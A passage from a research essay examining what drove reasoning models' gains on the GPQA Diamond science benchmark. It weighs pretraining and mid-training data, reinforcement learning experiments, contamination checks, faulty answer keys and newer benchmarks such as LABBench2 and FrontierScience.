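The base models in the earlier experiments had already been trained on a lot of material that prepares a model for reasoning. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba first trained its models on more than 30 trillion tokens of general text. In a second stage, it increased the share of science, engineering, mathematics, code, reasoning and synthetic data. Qwen3-14B-Base went through this second stage, so it had already been trained on extra science before it gained 15 points on GPQA from mathematics problems alone.

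DeepSeek did not deliberately include synthetic data in V3-Base's pretraining, which used only web pages and e-books. But *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models, so V3-Base may have indirectly acquired knowledge from those models. The pretraining data also included a substantial amount of mathematics and code. R1-Zero was therefore probably exposed to a great many example solutions in pretraining, even though its later training included none.

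Some developers now add such material systematically. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used a Qwen3 reasoning model to turn each of about 14 million documents into a difficult, graduate-level science question. The same model then answered the questions without seeing the documents, and NVIDIA added the results to the pretraining data. Data of this kind combines three of the six possible causes (new pretraining data, practice on science questions and distillation from a stronger model), which makes their effects impossible to separate.

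In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested how the mixture of mid-training data affects later reinforcement learning. They mid-trained seven base models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, on about 27 billion tokens and then applied reinforcement learning. The mixtures covered mathematics only, mathematics and code, or mathematics, code and worked solutions to science problems.

GPQA Diamond scores rose by 17 to 28 points during reinforcement learning when the mid-training data included science. Adding science to a mixture of mathematics and code raised the average over mathematics, code and GPQA by 3 to 6 points, while changing the reinforcement learning problems made a difference of less than 2 points. Since GPQA is a third of that average, it must have risen by 9 to 18 points if the mathematics and code scores stayed the same.

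This is the most direct evidence that pretraining data affects how much reinforcement learning improves science performance. But part of the gain may come from format, because worked science solutions teach a model how to present an answer as well as how to reach one. One base model, the 8-billion-parameter Granite-3.3, scored 22.6% on GPQA, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Mid-training on mathematics alone raised its mathematics average from 9% to 36% but lowered its GPQA score to 17.3%. A score that far below 25% suggests that many answers were unreadable rather than wrong.

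Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, introduced reasoning data even earlier. They trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens. For some models, a fifth of the tokens were questions with worked answers, while the control model had none. All the models then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The early data gave a lead that grew at each stage and reached 19% on the hardest tests. More fine-tuning did not let the control model catch up. The largest of the added datasets was 56% mathematics, 17% code, and 27% science and general reasoning combined, so the effect of the science data alone is unknown.

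They also found that adding high-quality solutions to an already diverse mixture barely improved the model right after pretraining but added 4% after fine-tuning. Two base models can therefore have nearly equal scores and still respond differently to the same later training. Even if OpenAI published the GPQA scores of the base models behind GPT-4o and o1, equal scores would not rule out a contribution from new data.

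*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter base model, compares adding the same reasoning examples at two different points in training. Mixing them into general pretraining raised pass@N, but saving them for a separate final stage worked substantially better. Its developers infer that the model learns more than an answer format in this stage.

### A study that controls every stage

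All of these experiments start with web text whose contents nobody fully knows. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small, 100-million-parameter models entirely on artificial arithmetic problems.

A program generates each problem as a network of quantities that depend on one another. A problem's difficulty is the number of operations needed to solve it. For example, if a zoo has 3 lions and twice as many bears, finding the total number of animals takes two operations, 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 + 6 = 9. The researchers can also present the same network as a story about schools and teachers, to get a new context with identical mathematics. They count an answer as correct only if every step is right, so lucky guesses can't inflate scores when a model gets many attempts, the way they do on GPQA.

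In the first experiment, the team pretrained the model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then ran reinforcement learning on problems from one of four difficulty ranges and compared single-attempt accuracy with pass@128.

- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. The model became more reliable at problems it could already solve.
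- On problems with 11 to 20 operations, pass@128 rose as well, by up to 42 points, when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. The base model could solve problems in that range occasionally but not reliably.

Training problems that were too easy or too hard did not bring the same benefit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's ability only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are just beyond what the model can do reliably.

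The second experiment measured how much a model must see of a new context in pretraining before reinforcement learning can teach it to reason there. In pretraining, the model saw problems with up to 20 operations in one context, but any problems it saw in the second had only two. Reinforcement learning then used both contexts equally. When the second context made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to learn to reason in it. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

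A little basic material was thus enough for the model to learn long solutions in the new context. By analogy, a model might learn to solve long problems about enzyme kinetics if its pretraining data included simple explanations of the subject, but would not if the data included nothing about it.

The analogy is limited because half of the reinforcement learning problems came from the second context, so the model practiced on that context directly rather than transferring skill from another subject. The 1% threshold may also not hold for large models. One percent is 100 million tokens here but 148 billion in V3's pretraining data, and the experiment does not show whether the share or the amount matters. Finally, each problem contains all the facts needed to solve it, whereas biology questions usually require outside knowledge.

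A third experiment divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning costs as much as mid-training on

5/3 × (number of problems) × (attempts per problem) × (tokens per attempt)

tokens. With 6 attempts of 2,048 tokens, one problem costs as much as about 20,500 tokens of mid-training. Combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Mostly mid-training with a little reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems slightly beyond the pretraining range, while the hardest problems benefited from more reinforcement learning.

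### Why the two causes interact

R1-Zero could not learn anything from a question if all 16 of its attempts failed. The table shows how the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts depends on the success rate of a single attempt.

| Chance that a single attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |

Suppose better pretraining data raises a model's chance of success on a set of hard questions from 0.1% to 1%. Its score would still be close to zero, but it could learn from about nine times as many of the questions. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the same mechanism, in which mathematics and code in the pretraining data let the base model write plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning strengthens the good ones.

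The gain from better reasoning is also proportional to the share of test questions for which the model knows the necessary facts. In the earlier toy calculation, more reliable steps raised the score on six-step questions by 28 points for a model that knew the facts for 80% of them. The same improvement would add only 11 points for a model that knew the facts for 30%. Mathematics training would then seem to have helped the first model much more, although it taught both the same skill.

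### Bringing out ability or adding it

The controlled study strongly supports the view that reinforcement learning only brings out what pretraining supplied. Reinforcement learning failed without earlier exposure to a context and did not raise pass@128 on familiar problems. Runwal and colleagues add that AIME scores stayed near zero when they applied reinforcement learning directly to most of their base models. They also found that mid-training changed more than 90% of a model's weights and reinforcement learning only about 5%. This last finding is weaker evidence, because a small change to the weights can have a large effect on behavior.

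The best evidence that reinforcement learning also adds ability comes from the same study. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the base model almost never solved in 128 attempts, and some of its solutions to hard problems had structures unlike those it had learned in the familiar context. Runwal and colleagues also report that their Granite models gradually solved training problems that had at first seemed unsolvable. This is weaker evidence, because a problem can seem unsolvable when the model just needs more attempts.

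The two views are compatible if "ability" means combining known steps into longer solutions, because a model can learn the steps in pretraining and learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. In chemistry, such training could help a model plan a long synthesis from reactions it has read about. It would probably help less with a biology question that depends on one obscure fact, because there is much less to combine.

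## Contamination checks and newer test sets

A model can score higher without getting better at science if its training data contained the test questions. Suppose a model can solve half the questions on a test without memorized answers, and has memorized the answers to 40% of them, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. It gets the memorized 40% right and solves half of the other 60%, so it scores 70%. An equally able model trained before the questions spread online would score 50%, so the newer model would seem 20 points better.

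### What a leak would do to each subject

By the same arithmetic, o1 would have had to memorize 54% of GPQA Diamond for a leak to explain its whole gain. GPT-4o missed 49.4% of the questions and o1 scored 26.7 points higher, and 26.7/49.4 is 54%. A copy of the test contains all three subjects, so a leak should expose them about equally.

| Subject | GPT-4o's score | Gain expected from an even leak of 54% | o1's actual gain | Share o1 would have had to memorize |
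|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 61.6 | 21 | 7.6 | 20% |
| Chemistry | 40.2 | 32 | 24.5 | 41% |
| Physics | 59.5 | 22 | 33.3 | 82% |

If the same share of questions had leaked in each subject, biology and physics scores would have risen by about the same amount, because GPT-4o started at a similar level in both. The gain in physics was 11 points larger than expected, or about two standard errors. The gain in biology was 13 points smaller than expected, but with only 19 questions that is little more than one standard error. For leakage alone to explain the scores, o1 would have had to memorize four times as large a share of the physics questions as of the biology questions.

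Exposure to test questions can differ by subject. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on MMLU by hiding part of a question and having the model fill it in. It flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorized on average, and the rate was highest in science, technology and mathematics for every model. However, that category does not separate biology from physics. The method may also count skill as memorization. R1 often came close to the hidden text but never reproduced it exactly, and a model can use knowledge of physics to guess which wrong options a question writer would include.

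### Filters and paraphrases

DeepSeek tried to keep test questions out of its training data by removing any text that shared ten consecutive words with a test question or its reference solution. This filter removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. DeepSeek acknowledges that paraphrases can get past the filter, so tests released before 2024, including GPQA, may be contaminated.

For example, the invented genetics problem began with "A recessive disease affects 1 in 2,500 people in a large population that mates at random." A web page might word this as "In a big, randomly mating population, one person in 2,500 has a certain recessive condition." The two sentences share no ten-word sequence, so the filter would keep the page, and a model trained on it could learn the solution.

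R1 and V3 share their pretraining data, so if a leak widened R1's lead over V3 on GPQA, it more likely came from paraphrased test questions in R1's later training. DeepSeek took the science examples in R1's large fine-tuning set from public textbooks and online repositories, which may contain questions similar to GPQA's.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied such reworded duplicates. They searched for them in all the post-training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and fine-tuned Olmo 3 and Qwen models on duplicates of test questions. The models also improved on questions from the same benchmark that were not in the training data. Training on questions that merely resembled the test questions did not have this effect. At realistic rates of contamination, reworded duplicates could raise scores on unseen questions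 about as much as exact copies did, or more.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, measured how training on GPQA test questions affects GPQA scores. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 40.3% after fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, and 49.6% when the fine-tuning data also included solutions to half of the test questions. The same change raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 39.2% to 42.8%. Adding test questions to a short run of reinforcement learning made no clear difference.

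Leaking half the test, with worked solutions, raised these small models' scores by 4 to 9 points. A much larger model can memorize more from less exposure, so this result does not set an upper limit on what o1 could have gained. Wang, Li and colleagues also found that methods for detecting leaks work poorly on reasoning models, so when such a method finds no leak, that is only weak evidence that there was none.

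### Rewritten questions

Another way to test for memorization is to change the questions and see whether scores fall. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn each mathematics problem into a template, with one program to fill in new values and another to compute the answer. For example, a problem about giving away 2 of 5 apples becomes a problem about giving away x of y apples, where x is less than y. The table shows the average scores of 16 models, in percent.

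| Test | Original questions | New versions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 94.85 | 95.20 | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME (hard but little used) | 58.34 | 57.30 | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21 | 72.13 | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46 | 70.25 | −14.21 |
| GPQA Diamond | 79.27 | 79.42 | +0.15 |

All 16 models did worse on the new versions of the AIME 2024 problems. The drop was half as large for AIME 2025, which had circulated for less time, and there was almost no drop for Beyond-AIME, which is at least as hard but less widely used. Familiarity with the original problems would explain this pattern better than extra difficulty in the new ones. This is a reason for some caution about AIME 2024 scores, but even if they were inflated by 14 points, most of o1's lead of more than 60 points over GPT-4o would remain.

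On GPQA, the average score did not fall, and individual models' scores changed by −2.3 to +3.5 points. This is the most direct evidence that models' GPQA scores do not come from memorizing the exact questions. It is weaker than the evidence for mathematics because no program can compute the answers to most GPQA questions, so language models checked the 871 new versions instead. Cheng, Liu and colleagues do not use the GPQA result as a measure of familiarity.

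If the checking removed difficult versions more often than easy ones, the new set would be easier than the original, which could hide a drop in scores. A model that had learned from paraphrases of GPQA might also do well on further paraphrases. All 16 models are newer than o1, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result applies to those three only by analogy.

*The Metanym Game* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 between 12 models' scores on GPQA Diamond and their scores on a test with freshly generated items. If a single developer had trained on GPQA, its models' GPQA scores should be too high for their results on the new items. But the correlation would stay high if leaks had helped all models equally, or if newer and more capable models had seen more of the test. The second kind of leak could produce a jump between generations.

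### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys are unlikely to cause a jump in scores, because they mostly mark down models that find the true answer. Stronger models find it more often, so wrong keys tend to understate their lead.

To check GPQA, experts answered one another's questions. In the full collection, they chose the recorded answer 65% of the time, or about 74% after allowing for mistakes they acknowledged. Up to a quarter of those questions could therefore have been flawed. The Diamond subset should contain far fewer flawed questions, because it includes only those that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake.

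*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses patterns in many models' answers to look for wrong answer keys, and flags 6 of 165 GPQA Diamond questions. On such questions, weak models typically answer almost at random, while strong models agree on an option that the key marks as wrong. The key may be wrong, or the option may be an unusually convincing wrong answer, which is what the question writers were trying to create. If all six keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 96%. One of the six questions is about genomics, and a wrong key there would have a large effect on scores in the small biology subset.

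A larger audit of medical questions shows that such errors may have little effect on comparisons between models. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys of 612 questions, including 107 that all twelve tested models had missed. After a review of the first results, 125 questions remained flagged as flawed, outdated or open to another answer. Removing them raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged. Because the auditor was also a language model, it may share some of the other models' mistakes.

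### GPQA near its ceiling

Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) describes the benchmark as saturated, and the company no longer runs it on new models. Its table of 1 September 2026 includes most models from the period when reasoning models first appeared.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 50.25% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 53.79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 67.42% |
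| o1 | 73.23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 75.25% |
| o3 | 84.09% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (highest score) | 95.45% |

The jump also appears in these independent runs but is somewhat smaller. o1 leads GPT-4o by 19 or 23 points, depending on the version, compared with 27 in OpenAI's own results. Extended thinking adds 8 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, compared with 10 in the published scores.

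The highest score is 189 correct answers out of 198. Fourteen other models are within 3 points of it, or at most six questions, and the standard error of scores this high is about 1.5 points. The top model is from February 2026 and scores higher than newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol. At this level, the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better at science.

Faulty answer keys leave even less room for improvement. If about 4% of the keys are wrong, which is the most the six flagged questions would imply, they could account for seven of the leader's nine errors. A much better model could then gain only one point by answering correctly. Any further gain would have to come from predicting the question writers' mistakes or from having memorized the key. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that easy questions are more likely than hard ones to appear word for word in training data, so only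 a few hard questions that have not leaked remain informative in an old test. These problems have little effect on the comparison between GPT-4o and o1, since both scored far below the ceiling.

### LABBench2

Testing models on new questions is a way to check for contamination without having to find leaks. LABBench2, for example, is a newer set of more than 1,900 biology research tasks. Laurent and colleagues measured a drop of 26 to 46 points from LAB-Bench to LABBench2 on the types of task that both benchmarks share, and every model's score fell.

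A drop of this size does not show that the old scores came from leaked questions, because several other things changed. Models now have to write an answer instead of choosing one, which removes the benefit of guessing. A model that knows half of the answers and guesses the rest scores 62.5% with four options and 50% without them. Options can also give the answer away. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) finds that models can often answer questions from popular benchmarks from the options alone. The protocols in LABBench2 are also longer, and many tasks require the model to find a paper or a database entry first.

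LABBench2 asks the same kind of question about figures and tables in three ways. The model gets an image of the figure or table, the whole paper, or neither, in which case it must find the paper itself. Scores are highest with the image and lowest when the model must find the paper. Recent models read the images well, even though the questions are new and have no answer options. Much of their difficulty on the other two versions therefore comes from finding information, which the original figure task did not test.

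Tools also matter a great deal. Web search and the ability to run code improved models' results on literature questions and DNA sequence tasks, and narrowed the gaps between models' scores on the sequence tasks. Tasks that required exact work on part of a long sequence were among the hardest, which fits the earlier result that longer thinking did not help Claude 3.7 Sonnet on such tasks.

The best test for leaks would compare an older and a newer model on both benchmarks. If the newer model leads because of leaked questions, its lead should shrink on the new questions. If both models' scores drop by about the same number of points, the more likely cause is that the new questions are harder.

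### FrontierScience

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents an OpenAI benchmark of original questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Former medalists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote the first part, whose answers are a number, an expression or a short phrase. Scientists wrote the second part, a set of research problems that should take a specialist at least three to five hours. OpenAI published 100 olympiad questions and 60 research questions and kept several hundred others private to check later whether models do better on the published ones.

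GPT-5 grades the research answers on a ten-point scale, and an answer counts as correct if it earns at least seven points. GPT-5.2 scored highest, with 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research questions, compared with 92% on GPQA. The difference is again poor evidence of contamination, because the writers discarded or changed questions that OpenAI's internal models could already answer, which would lower the scores even if no GPQA question had leaked.

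The physics advantage that o1 showed on GPQA does not reappear. Models did best in chemistry on both the olympiad and research questions, with physics second on the olympiad questions and biology second on the research questions. Wang, Lin and colleagues describe performance as comparable across subjects. The research part has only 20 published questions per subject, so its order could easily be due to chance. Discarding questions that models could solve would also tend to make the subjects equally hard.

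The results by reasoning effort are more useful for explaining the original jump. With more thinking, GPT-5.2's score rose from 67.5% to 77.1% on the olympiad questions and from 18% to 25% on the research questions. The questions were new, so the gains could not have come from recalling leaked answers. At least in this later model, longer thinking improves performance on unfamiliar science problems. However, o3 did slightly worse on the research questions at high effort than at medium effort.

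Neither LABBench2 nor FrontierScience includes hands-on laboratory work. Laurent and colleagues note that LABBench2 also leaves out tasks with unclear goals and projects that take days or weeks. FrontierScience has no human baseline. A high score on either benchmark shows that a model can answer difficult questions about research, but not how much it would help someone working in a laboratory. Measuring that requires a controlled trial in which some people do the work with a model and others without one.
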